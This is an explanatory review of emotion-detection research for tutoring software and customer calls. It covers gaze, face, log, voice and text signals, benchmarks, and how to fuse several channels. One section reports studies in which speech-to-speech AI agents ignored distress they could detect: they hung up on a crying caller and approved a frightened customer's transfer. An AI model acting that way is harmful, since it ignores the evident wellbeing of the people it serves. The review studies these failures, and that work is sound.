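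In *Affect-Sensitive Instructional Strategies for Synchronous Distance Learning*, a report on training US Navy submariners, Morrison and Fedele (2020) interviewed 12 researchers, almost all of whom chose eye tracking as the best single signal. Gaze seems best suited to detecting attention. D'Mello and Jensen describe a biology tutor in ordinary high-school classes that used gaze to estimate when students' minds were wandering. When a student's eyes stop moving along a line of text, that is a fairly direct sign that reading has stopped, but it is less useful for telling whether the student is bored, anxious or thinking about the last sentence.

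Morrison and Fedele recommended using students' audio and video feeds. They assumed emotion researchers agreed that people display the emotion they feel unless they are trying to deceive. Evidence that most people do not make the predicted face during an emotional episode counts against this claim. So does a study by Hoque and colleagues, cited by Bosch and colleagues, in which 90% of natural expressions of frustration included a smile, compared with 10% of acted ones.

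### Models without classroom training

Developers can now skip classroom observations by prompting a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to rate a student's face. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested five vision-language models on DAiSEE, a public collection of ten-second webcam clips of people taking online lessons. The researchers gave each model the middle frame of 300 clips and asked it to choose one of four levels of engagement. The best model was right 39% of the time, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common level. No model's kappa exceeded about 0.10.

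The results depended too much on the wording of the prompt. One model, LLaVA, scored 5% with a bare four-point scale and 39% when the prompt told it to describe the face and posture first. Given the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o refused to describe the person in 98% of the images. The researchers' software counted each refusal as the second-highest level of engagement, so GPT-4o's accuracy of 36% is meaningless. A third model, CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists showed the same student rather than the same level of engagement.

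The models did far better on photographs of whole classes. CLIP and GPT-4o reached kappas of about 0.60 with their best prompts, though CLIP managed only 0.10 with another. The labels for these photographs came from visible behaviour. A raised hand counted as high engagement, reading or writing as fairly high, and a phone or a bowed head as none. Goyal and colleagues then averaged the scores over the students in each picture. A model could therefore do well by recognising what the students were doing, without estimating how they felt.

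All five models were released before 2026, and a single frame is a harder test than video. But DAiSEE is also hard for models trained on its labelled data, which reach accuracies of 55% to 65%.

Obvious expressions are easier to detect than engagement. Wang, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, tested two open models on 5,000 images of students watching teaching videos, 1,000 for each of five expressions. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. For happy faces, Llama 3.2 scored 0.92 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.83. For confused faces they scored 0.27 and 0.65, so a school's results would depend heavily on which model its supplier chose. Both models were right when they labelled a student "distracted", but they identified only 1% or 2% of the distracted cases.

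Chat-based tutors can also use the student's words. In Zhang's study of programming students, the three language models labelled 22% of students' messages as confused and 9% as frustrated. Classroom observers found confusion in 2% to 4% of moments. Students often write to a tutor because they are stuck, which could explain much of the difference, but the models may also label any question as confused. Zhang had no human-labelled messages to check against and calls this the study's most important limitation. *MathBuddy* (2025) describes a mathematics tutor that estimates emotion from both text and face. The paper has human labels, but only for 224 student utterances.

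Language models were trained on a great deal of writing about confused people, but not on classroom observers' records, which were unavailable. Vanacore and colleagues therefore suggest including the older detectors' estimates in the language model's prompt.

### Why confusion is hard to see

Confusion is the state a tutor could most usefully act on, and it is one of the hardest to detect in both faces and logs. Dong, Wang and colleagues' *ConfusionBench* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that the most reliable facial sign is a lowered brow with tightened eyelids (action units 4 and 7). But students who are concentrating look roughly the same, which is why the BROMP manual warns observers about scowls. Bosch and colleagues' detector relied on different signs, chiefly changes in how far the brows were raised, along with movements of the lips, chin and head. Either the two groups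 of students showed confusion differently or confusion has no single facial expression.

The signs are also brief and may last one or two seconds, while DAiSEE gives one label to each ten-second video clip. Dong and colleagues report that some clips labelled as confused show hardly any sign of confusion, and that some labelled as not confused do show signs of it.

To get cleaner labels, Dong and colleagues cut the DAiSEE clips into two-second pieces. Qwen3-VL, a small open model, picked out 609 of the original clips as likely to contain confusion. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, then flagged 1,348 of the 3,045 pieces in those clips. Two researchers checked the flagged pieces against a list of signs and kept 301. Two experts on facial expression then judged each remaining piece. They confirmed 224, rejected 31 and were unsure about 46, leaving about a quarter unconfirmed after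 three rounds of screening for visible signs.

The researchers tested both models on 450 pieces, including the 31 that the experts rejected and 195 added pieces with none of the listed signs. Gemini classified 80% of the pieces correctly. It detected 89% of the confused pieces, and 75% of the pieces it flagged were in fact confused. Qwen classified 69% correctly and detected only 53% of the confused pieces.

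These scores are probably too high, especially Gemini's. The same two models had selected the confused pieces, so the test contains no confusion that Gemini missed during screening. Most of the pieces without confusion are easy, because the researchers chose them for showing no signs at all. A student who scowls while concentrating is harder to classify, and the test can include few such students. The experts also labelled each piece from two silent seconds of a face, without seeing the exercise or hearing anything the student said.

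A second test used ten videos of about five minutes each, in which Dong and colleagues marked the start and end of each episode of confusion. They marked 101 episodes, and Gemini reported 201. Even when a slight overlap counted as a match, only 38% of Gemini's episodes matched one the researchers had marked. Gemini found 76% of the marked episodes and Qwen found 53%. Gemini often labelled ambiguous moments, such as a hand on the chin, as confusion.

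The published scores also imply that the researchers marked an unusually large share of the footage as confused, more than half overall and all of one video. In a class where observers see confusion 2% to 4% of the time, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

Logs can also be ambiguous. A student who reads a problem carefully and one who has no idea how to start can both go forty seconds without a click. The next action may show which is which, since a correct answer suggests thought and a hint request suggests trouble, but by then the moment to help may have passed. A program could also ask the student, which would interrupt them but would at least distinguish the two.

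### Choosing a signal

| Signal | Accuracy in these studies | When it gives an estimate | What the school needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Mean AUC 0.57 in the physics game, 0.77 in ASSISTments | Almost always | No equipment, but new features and labels for each program |
| Webcam with a trained classifier | Mean AUC 0.67 in the physics game | About two-thirds of the time | A cheap camera and labelled video |
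| Vision-language model | Kappa of 0.10 or less for engagement in single frames; 69% to 80% accuracy on ConfusionBench | When the face is visible | A camera and computing, with no labelled video |
| Chair, mouse and skin sensors, with face and logs | 79% for frustration in the laboratory, where chance was 58% | While the student uses or wears them | Special equipment for every student |

For most schools, logs are the sensible place to start, because they cost little to collect and cover nearly the whole lesson. A camera adds some accuracy for states that show on the face, such as delight, but a tutor has more need to know about other states. Chairs and wearable sensors are the hardest to justify outside research, since a school would have to buy, fit and maintain them for a modest and uncertain gain. Few schools face the choice yet. *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring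 Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) reviewed 30 studies of 27 tutors that respond to emotion and observed that most such systems have never left research.

Cameras also reduce students' goodwill. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students video scenarios of teaching software, some of which monitored students' gaze or facial expressions. Students disliked both kinds of monitoring, although the researchers had expected gaze tracking to bother them less because where someone looks seems less personal than what their face shows. When asked to rank their ethical concerns, students put autonomy and privacy first and accuracy lower, so a more accurate camera might not change their minds. Earlier research that Han and colleagues cite suggests that students who are uncomfortable being monitored may change their behaviour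 or try to fool the system, which would make its estimates worse.

The scenarios compared using cameras with using no sensing, so they don't show how students feel about software that infers boredom from their clicks. A log-based detector is easy to ignore because students can't see it, and many would not know it was there unless the school told them.

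## Detecting emotion in customer calls from voice and words

Emotion detectors in call centres use the sound of the call, the words or both, because call centres usually have no video of the caller and no log of attempted answers like a tutoring program's. The choice of signal matters because callers can be polite while furious or swear while cheerful.

### From the phone line to an estimate

Software that scores a call typically works in five steps.

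1. It separates the speakers. This is easy if the phone system records the caller and the agent on separate channels. If both are on one channel, the software has to work out from the voices who is speaking. A mistake here can attribute the caller's anger to the agent, and the later steps can't correct it.
2. It cuts the call into pieces. Some systems use a whole turn, while Petrushin used chunks of one to three seconds. Background noise can hide the pauses where the software would cut, and when both people talk at once, a piece may contain two voices.
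3. It converts the sound of each piece into numbers.
4. It transcribes the words, if the detector uses them. Speech recognisers struggle with noise, overlapping voices and very short replies.
5. It classifies each piece, and may then combine the results into a score for the whole call.

Petrushin's detector shows how the third step worked in 2000. For each utterance, it computed 43 numbers describing pitch, energy (heard as loudness), speaking rate and formants, which are the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. An algorithm then ranked the numbers by how well they separated the emotions. The top four were the maximum, variability, range and average of pitch.

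Newer systems usually replace this list with features learned by a neural network. A network such as WavLM, trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, turns each fraction of a second of audio into a long list of numbers. Developers average these lists over the clip and train a small classifier on the result. The numbers contain more information than Petrushin's 43, but nobody chose them to represent pitch or loudness, so it is harder to explain why a clip scored as angry.

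A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. The pitch of most adult voices is below 300 hertz, so software has to infer it from the higher overtones. Loudness is also unreliable, because it depends on how close the caller holds the phone. Michael and colleagues tested the effect of the line by passing acted recordings through a simulated one. One model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.2%, and another's rose from 80.0% to 83.3%. The limited frequency range therefore seems to have little effect on the accuracy of current models, but the simulation did not include street noise or a second voice.

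### From actors to real callers

Petrushin first tried to distinguish five acted emotions, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time. A simple method that compared each utterance with the most similar ones in the training data reached about 55% accuracy but hardly ever recognised fear. A neural network reached about 65%, and a vote among 15 networks about 70%. Together, the 15 networks recognised anger and sadness 70% to 80% of the time but fear only 35% to 53%.

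The call-centre study used 56 phone-quality messages, mostly angry or neutral, recorded by 18 amateur actors. The detector sorted chunks of these messages into "agitation" and "calm" with 73% to 77% accuracy. This is a weaker result than 70% accuracy across five emotions, because guessing between two equally common categories would be right half the time.

Bromuri, Henkel and colleagues trained an emotion detector on real service calls in *Using AI to predict service agent stress from emotion patterns* (2020). Experts labelled 27,889 three-second snippets from 363 calls, and the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 68% for discrete emotions. The researchers then ran it for a month in a call centre, collecting data from 40 agents in another 4,672 calls. A second model used the pattern of detected emotions to predict whether the agent was stressed, with a balanced accuracy of 80%.

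The stress model probably did better than the emotion detector it relied on because it had only two categories and drew on many snippets, so some errors cancelled out. This makes it more plausible as a measure of a whole call than of a single moment. Bromuri and colleagues suggest using it to monitor agents' stress continuously and give them early warnings.

Research systems still make many mistakes on natural speech. In 2025 Interspeech, a speech research conference, hosted a contest that used more than 324 hours of podcast recordings. Teams classified each clip as anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral. The winning entry, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models and classified 43% of the clips correctly. The test contained 400 clips from each category, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The entry's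 macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, was 0.43, compared with about 0.35 for the best system in a similar contest a year earlier.

Call-centre work is simpler than the contest in one way, because a call centre does not need to recognise contempt or surprise. But callers usually have worse microphones than podcast speakers, and a call centre cannot leave out clips on which annotators disagree, as the organisers did in the test. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025), which describes an entry that finished in the top three, reports that such clips made up 19% of the training data.

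Both teams trained on the annotators' disagreements instead of discarding them. If three annotators chose "happy" and two chose "neutral", the model learned to predict 60% happy and 40% neutral. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues instead gave their models a single correct answer for each clip, the average F1 score fell by 8%.

### What the words add

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, the organisers' report (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025), highlights the success of systems that used both sound and text. In Feng and colleagues' system, adding a transcript raised the macro-F1 modestly, from 0.376 to 0.389 with WavLM and from 0.383 to 0.402 with another speech model.

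Words help most with valence. In a second part of the contest, teams predicted each speaker's valence (how pleasant they sounded) and arousal (how activated). Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025), who got the best valence score, note in *Lessons Learnt* that arousal depends more on sound and valence more on text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the annotators, a version of their system that used words scored 0.682 for valence, against 0.653 for the organisers' speech-only baseline. For arousal it scored 0.674, against 0.670. This fits the weakness of Petrushin's "agitation" category, which mixed happy callers with angry ones.

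*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* tested how much a detector can learn from words alone. In the study, 179 Dutch speakers chatted in writing with what they believed were customer-service chatbots. Student workers wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending, sometimes by deliberately misunderstanding the customer. The 2,148 conversations covered flights, online orders, travel bookings and telephone services.

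Language models trained on these conversations correctly identified the emotion in about 74% of customer turns, but half the turns were neutral and the macro-F1 was only about 0.43. The emotions a company would most want to catch were among the hardest to identify.

| State | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Detector's F1 (Dutch / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
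| Anger | 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.40 |
| Annoyance | 0.32 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Confusion | 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.15 |

Gratitude is easy because people write "thank you". Annoyance has fewer fixed phrases, and even the annotators often disagreed about it.

The customers often disagreed with the annotators. After finishing their 12 conversations, participants labelled their own messages in the first one. Agreement between these labels and the annotators' was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.61 among the annotators. Some of the gap may come from the method, since participants had no training in labelling and were acting out invented problems.

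The researchers also tried to predict the emotion of the customer's next turn before the customer wrote it. Their best model was right about 55% of the time, only slightly better than always predicting "neutral". GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model that they did not train for the task, was right 16% of the time in Dutch and 21% in English. The customer's next emotion was somewhat related to the company's behaviour. When the supposed chatbot replied inappropriately, anger made up 24% of the emotions in the customer's next turn. When it requested information, 72% of them were neutral.

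Callers can answer a question with a single syllable, while customers who write have to put their complaint into words. *VocalAffectBench (2026)* gives the example of a customer who says "that's fine", which could be a concession, a joke or a sign of frustration. In Michael and colleagues' recordings of patients talking to an automated agent, about 59% of turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in the acted dataset IEMOCAP. Two patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and the annotators judged only one of them frustrated.

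A transcript alone is almost useless for detecting frustration in one-word replies. The 30 labelled calls contained 39 one-word turns that annotators had marked as frustrated. Michael and colleagues gave the transcripts to five language models, and each model flagged only three or four of these turns. Short replies were not much harder for people. All three annotators agreed on 75% of one-word turns and 79% of turns of eleven words or more, though they could also listen to the surrounding conversation.

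### A detector for live customer calls

*Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls* (Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani, 2026) describes a detector for companies' automated phone agents. It classifies each thing a caller says as negative (angry, irritated or dissatisfied) or non-negative. The agent could then transfer the call to a person or reply more sympathetically. The detector had to work during the call, on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. It could use only the sound of the current utterance, because the existing phone system processed nothing else.

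The researchers had many recordings but few labels, so they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as an annotator. They gave it their guide for human annotators, tried six ways of prompting it, and compared its labels with experts' judgements. When Gemini also received the text of the last three exchanges between caller and agent, its recall for negative utterances rose from 38% to 60%, while its precision fell from 75% to 61%.

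The researchers chose a prompt that told Gemini to play the role of an analyst and gave it the same context. With this prompt, Gemini reached a precision of 68%, a recall of 51% and a kappa of 0.4 with the human labels. It then labelled the training data, which contained 32,040 utterances after the researchers removed some of the non-negative ones. This recall means that Gemini missed about half the negative utterances in the test. If it did the same in the training data, the detector was trained on many negative utterances labelled as non-negative.

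Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani used these labels to train Qwen 2 Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters that accepts sound. It took an average of 7.4 seconds per utterance on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for a live call, so they used distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one's outputs. The small model, Aero, has 1.5 billion parameters. It learned from both Qwen's answers and the probabilities Qwen assigned to possible answers, so it could also learn how uncertain those answers were. The two models divide text into different units, so their probabilities do not match one to one, and the researchers compared them using a distance measure that does not require a match.

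Aero took 2.6 seconds, which is fast enough to transfer a caller who is becoming angry but would be an awkward pause before every reply.

They tested the models on two sets of real customer utterances, which they had collected in different ways.

- ProdEval has 1,596 utterances, of which 566 are negative. The researchers searched for calls in which the automated agent had misunderstood the caller, a common cause of frustration, and added some random calls. The annotators heard the whole call. The set includes irritated replies as short as "yes" or "no".
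- CueEval has 206 utterances, of which 92 are negative. The negative ones came from segments that the company's existing process had marked for swearing or anger, and the others from neutral or satisfied callers. The annotators judged each utterance without the full conversation.

CueEval is therefore much easier, because most of its negative callers used openly angry words. The researchers consider ProdEval the more realistic set.

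They also used two public datasets, MELD (scenes from the television series *Friends*) and IEMOCAP. They converted the labels to their own two categories, counting anger and disgust as negative, along with frustration in IEMOCAP. The table gives recall and precision for negative utterances in ProdEval, then balanced accuracy for all four sets. The paper labels the last four columns ROC-AUC, but the figures match balanced accuracy.

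| Model and input | ProdEval recall | ProdEval precision | ProdEval | CueEval | MELD | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text | 35% | 63% | 62% | 68% | 55% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1, text | 39% | 61% | 63% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen 2, text | 39% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen 3, text | 36% | 62% | 62% | 68% | 70% | 65% |
| WavLM arousal score, sound | 54% | 72% | 70% | 53% | 59% | 78% |
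| Kimi Audio, sound, not trained on the calls | 54% | 69% | 71% | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, sound, not trained on the calls | 40% | 68% | 65% | 88% | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen 2 Audio, trained on the calls | 46% | 65% | 66% | 81% | 66% | 70% |
| Aero, distilled from Qwen 2 Audio | 49% | 67% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 70% |

Every model that used sound detected more of the negative utterances in ProdEval than any model that used only the transcript. This fits Michael and colleagues' finding that transcripts of short replies contain little information about emotion.

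Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani recommend Aero because it had the highest average recall over the four sets, at 78.5%. Its weakest result was on ProdEval, the most realistic set, where it caught 49% of the 566 negative utterances. Its high average comes partly from *Friends*, where it caught 91% of the negative lines but also flagged two-thirds of the others. About a third of the utterances it flagged in ProdEval were not negative, and that share would be much larger in live use, since fewer than 1% of the company's conversations contained clear negative emotion.

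A much simpler detector had higher recall and precision than Aero on ProdEval and took only 0.7 seconds. It used a version of WavLM that estimates arousal and counted every utterance above a fixed threshold as negative. It does not estimate valence, but customers are so rarely excited or happy that an agitated caller is usually annoyed. On CueEval, it caught only 40% of the negative utterances, probably because many callers used angry words without raising their voices. On *Friends*, where characters are often excited for pleasant reasons, only 29% of the utterances it flagged were negative. Petrushin's old division into agitated and calm therefore still works for some calls, and a company could combine an arousal score with a transcript to catch swearing.

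The untrained Kimi Audio had a higher balanced accuracy than Aero on all four sets. The researchers did not report Kimi Audio's speed on an ordinary processor, but it is about the size of Qwen 2 Audio. The distillation therefore mainly made a model of this kind run faster. The labels probably limited Aero's accuracy more than its size did, since its recall on ProdEval was almost the same as Gemini's when Gemini was labelling.

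### Voice agents that never output an emotion

In most automated phone agents, one program still transcribes the caller, a language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it. The language model receives only the words, so a separate detector such as Aero has to analyse the call audio to detect emotion in the caller's voice.

Newer agents use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. The model receives the caller's tone directly, so a frightened voice could in principle change the reply without any program recording "fear". This design needs no fixed list of emotions and can respond to states that nobody has labelled.

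*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) found that these models made little use of the caller's tone. The study tested four commercial systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In each of three scenarios, a simulated caller spoke the same opening words in two tones, and the correct action depended on the tone. The researchers ran each condition five times.

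In the first scenario, the system acted as an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who cried while saying that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call every time, as they did when the caller was calm. In another, a bank customer sounded frightened, which can be a sign of coercion, while authorising a transfer of $8,400. The systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. In the last scenario, a recruitment call for volunteers, every system signed up a caller whose agreement was plainly sarcastic.

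The systems usually failed even though they could detect the emotion. When the researchers played the opening clips and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems reliably recognised it. Instructing the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion helped in only one scenario, where they escalated the frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. In the emergency scenario, they mentioned the crying person's distress more often but still ended 19 of 20 calls.

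The voices were synthetic, and the sample was small, with three scenarios and five runs of each. But five human listeners recognised the intended emotion in every emotional clip, so the tone was clear enough to act on.

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found the same tendency in a larger test of 28 systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. The words in each scenario stayed the same while the sound changed, for example to a frightened whisper or a child's voice placing a bet. When the sound called for caution, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. A comparison system that received only the words did so 58% of the time, so access to the sound helped somewhat. The leading systems ignored resignation and confusion far more often than acute alarm. This is a particular problem for customer service, where a resigned caller may be about to cancel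 without ever raising his voice.

Models that only classify emotions also have trouble when tone and words disagree. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict (2026)* tested eight kinds of model, most of which did well on standard datasets but lost accuracy on recordings where tone and words conflicted, such as loving words spoken in terror. Michael and colleagues found that the prompt can determine whether a model uses tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns when told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, but four when given a general instruction that suited both audio and text.

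Over all 714 turns, two Gemini 2.5 models told to listen for tone did an average of 3 percentage points better with audio than with the transcript, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did 3.5 points worse with audio than with text, and two small open models did about 9 and 11 points worse. A company that switches from a transcript-based system to one that accepts sound therefore cannot assume that it will detect more frustration, and upgrading to a newer model might make detection worse.

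Training a classifier on the calls did not solve the problem either. A classifier based on WavLM matched the best prompted model overall, with a balanced accuracy of about 72%, but it detected none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls that Michael and colleagues added to their original six.

Agents that never explicitly label emotions are also harder to check. A company can store the scores from a separate detector and compare them with human labels, but with a speech-to-speech agent it may have only the replies and actions to examine. Asking the agent which emotion it detects is a poor substitute, since the systems that recognised the crying caller's distress still hung up on her. A better test is to play the agent the same words in different tones and see whether its replies or actions change.

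## Combining several signals

A detector that uses only the transcript will miss the strain in the voice of a caller who says "thank you, that's very helpful." One that uses only the sound may mistake a cheerful caller shouting over traffic for an angry one. Multimodal fusion, which combines several kinds of signal into one estimate, could correct both mistakes.

D'Mello and Kory (2015) explain in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems* why a second channel might help. It can fill gaps, since a speech detector has no input while the user is silent and a face tracker fails when a hand covers the face. It can also resolve ambiguity. A furrowed brow may mean that a student is confused or only that she is squinting at something far away, and two wrong answers in the tutor's log would make confusion more likely.

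A second channel may also add nothing. Noise on a phone line distorts the caller's pitch and garbles the transcript, so both channels fail together. One channel may be missing just when the other is unreliable. The channels can also be misaligned in time, as when a caller sighs before speaking. *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (2025) describes a system trained with some of its speech and text features shuffled in time, separately for each channel, so that it would not rely on exact alignment.

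### Early, late and joint fusion

Early fusion joins the channels before classification. In *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024), one network turns a recording into a list of numbers and another does the same for the transcript. A small network takes the two lists joined end to end, 232 numbers in all, and converts them into four probabilities, one for each emotion. This network can learn that a word matters only when it comes with a certain tone, but it needs training examples that contain both channels.

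Late fusion classifies each channel separately and combines only the results. In the same study, the sound model and the text model each produce four scores, and a final layer turns the eight scores into four probabilities. Developers can train the two models on different data. However, the final layer receives only the scores, so it has no information about which word the caller stressed.

Joint models merge the channels partway through, often with attention, a method that lets a network weight each part of one input by its relevance to another. *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2023) describes one built for calls to a French emergency centre. Its speech network produces a row of numbers for each short slice of sound, and its text network does so for each word or part of a word. The system roughly lines up the slices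 with the words. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give each slice and outputs a weighted mixture of the sound. It does the same in the other direction, averages the two results and converts them into probabilities for anger, fear, a positive state and a neutral one.

They compared this model with two simpler methods on 4,224 short segments of speech, divided equally among the four classes. The table shows what percentage of each class the larger version of each system identified.

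| Input | Anger | Fear | Neutral | Positive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 88.4 | 75.4 |
| Words only | 61.0 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| Both, by averaging the two models' probabilities | 79.7 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| Both, by joining the lists of numbers | 78.7 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 88.3 | 78.4 |
| Both, with attention in both directions | 82.4 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 87.9 | 79.4 |

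Adding the words helped, but the method made little difference, as attention scored only 0.4 points higher than plain averaging. Most of the gain from the words was in recognising anger. Recognition of fear, which might matter most to an emergency line, improved by less than two points.

A live system would probably gain less from combining signals, because people had typed the transcripts and the researchers kept only fear and neutral segments on which the annotators agreed. They also had too few angry callers, so they filled the anger class with annoyed or impatient agents.

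### The late-fusion rule

Averaging is the simplest form of late fusion, but probability theory supplies a different rule:

p(c | x1, x2) ∝ p(c | x1) × p(c | x2) / p(c)

Here c is an emotion, x1 is the voice and x2 is the words. p(c | x1) is the probability of the emotion given the voice alone, and p(c) is its prior probability, or base rate. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program calculates the right-hand side for every emotion, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

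In *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) derive the rule for systems that detect pedestrians with an ordinary camera and a thermal one.

1. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x1, x2) ∝ p(x1, x2 | c) × p(c).
2. If the two signals are independent once the emotion is known, p(x1, x2 | c) = p(x1 | c) × p(x2 | c).
3. By Bayes' rule again, p(x1 | c) ∝ p(c | x1) / p(c), and likewise for x2. Putting these into the first line gives the late-fusion rule.

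A program that multiplies two channels' estimates for an emotion also divides by that emotion's base rate, because each estimate already includes the base rate and multiplying them would count it twice. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (2013) shows that the program can skip the division if all classes are equally common.

The second step is the questionable one because it assumes that angry callers who raise their voices are no more likely to swear than angry callers who don't, and that the same holds among calm callers.

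Suppose the voice gives a probability of anger of 0.6, the words give 0.7, and the prior is 0.5.

- Anger: 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.84
- No anger: 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.24
- Probability of anger: 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.24) = 0.78

Averaging gives 0.65, which is lower than the estimate from the words alone, even though the voice also pointed towards anger. Chen and colleagues object to averaging because, they argue, agreement between two channels should raise confidence.

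The prior makes a large difference. If developers trained both detectors on equal numbers of angry and calm callers, but only 10% of real callers are angry, the same two scores give a 0.28 probability that the caller is angry.

### When both channels react to the same cue

Suppose a caller says "this is ridiculous". The text detector gives anger a probability of 0.7 because of the word "ridiculous". The speech detector also gives 0.7, but only because its network has learned to recognise the same word. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues note that their speech network also picks up some of the words, so this is quite possible. The second score adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.7. The rule instead gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, and a third detector giving 0.7 because of the same word would raise it to 0.93.

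In this case, averaging gives the correct answer of 0.7. Real channels usually fall between full independence and full duplication. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, compares partly overlapping evidence to two newspapers that base their stories on the same wire report. Reading both is better than reading one newspaper twice, but not as good as reading two independent reports.

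In the earlier example, if the voice score of 0.6 only weakly repeated the evidence in the words, the combined score should be 0.7 instead of 0.78. A phone line that transfers callers at 0.75 would then transfer this caller only because it had counted the same evidence twice.

The same problem occurs in robotics, where a program may combine several sensors that share a source of error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such measurements as independent makes the result overconfident, and recommends comparing the claimed uncertainty with the actual errors. A call centre could have people listen to the moments that its system scored at about 0.78 and check whether about 78% of the callers sounded angry. Another remedy is to train the final layer on examples with both channels, so that it can learn to discount the overlap. Chen and colleagues found that the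 rule improved pedestrian detection even when its assumption was false.

People don't reliably follow the rule either. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* tested it against people's judgements of actors' faces and the situations the actors were portraying, and found that how well people combined the two depended on the emotion and on the person. This matters for training because most labels come from people, so the ideal rule for inferring a feeling may not be the best way to predict an annotator's label.

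### How much a second channel adds

D'Mello and Kory collected 90 systems, most of them published between 2009 and 2013, that reported accuracy both for single channels and for the combination. They measured the gain from combining channels as a percentage of the best single channel's score. By this measure, the emergency-call system gained 5.3%, from 75.4 for its best single channel to 79.4 for the combination.

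About 85% of the systems beat their best single channel by more than 1%. The average gain was 9.83%, but a few very large gains pulled it up, and the median was 6.60%. The gain also depended on the kind of data:

| Training and test data | Average gain over the best single channel |
|---|---|
| Acted emotions | 12.7% |
| Emotions induced in an experiment, for example with films | 8.19% |
| Natural emotions | 4.59% |

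More than half of the systems used acted data and only a fifth used natural data, so the overall average describes actors better than students or callers. One possible explanation is that actors express an emotion in the face and voice at once, while a frustrated student may show it in only one or neither.

The 4.59% gain in accuracy may be an overestimate. When a study had tried several fusion methods, D'Mello and Kory used the best one. Half of the studies had 12 participants or fewer, and 62% did not clearly keep the people in the training data separate from those in the test data. However, fusion also lets a system give an estimate when a channel drops out, a benefit that the accuracy gain does not measure.

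A combined system was usually slightly more accurate than its best channel. The best channel's accuracy predicted the combined accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.87, and D'Mello and Kory found that adding the second-best channel's accuracy barely improved the prediction.

Kapoor and Picard's laboratory system for detecting interest was right 87% of the time when it combined posture, face and log. Posture alone, measured by the chair, was right 82% of the time, the face 67% and the log 57%, so the face and log together added five percentage points to posture. Litman and Forbes-Riley's four early detectors for spoken tutoring gained between 0.6% and 5.6% from using both voice and words.

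### Newer models

Developers can now send audio, text and video to one large model and ask it for the emotion, instead of designing the fusion themselves. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a profound change, because the models have knowledge of the world and can follow instructions. But the survey still lists the gap between different kinds of signal as one of the field's three main challenges.

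The gains from combining channels look much like those of a decade earlier. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) compares 19 large models and reports scores of 54.8% with text, 55.6% with video, 47.2% with audio and 61.0% with all three. The combined score is a relative gain of 9.7% over video alone, close to D'Mello and Kory's overall average. On natural speech, Feng and colleagues' system for podcasts gained 3.5% to 5% from adding a transcript, depending on the speech model, close to D'Mello and Kory's 4.59% for natural data. These studies used different measures and emotions, so the match is only rough.

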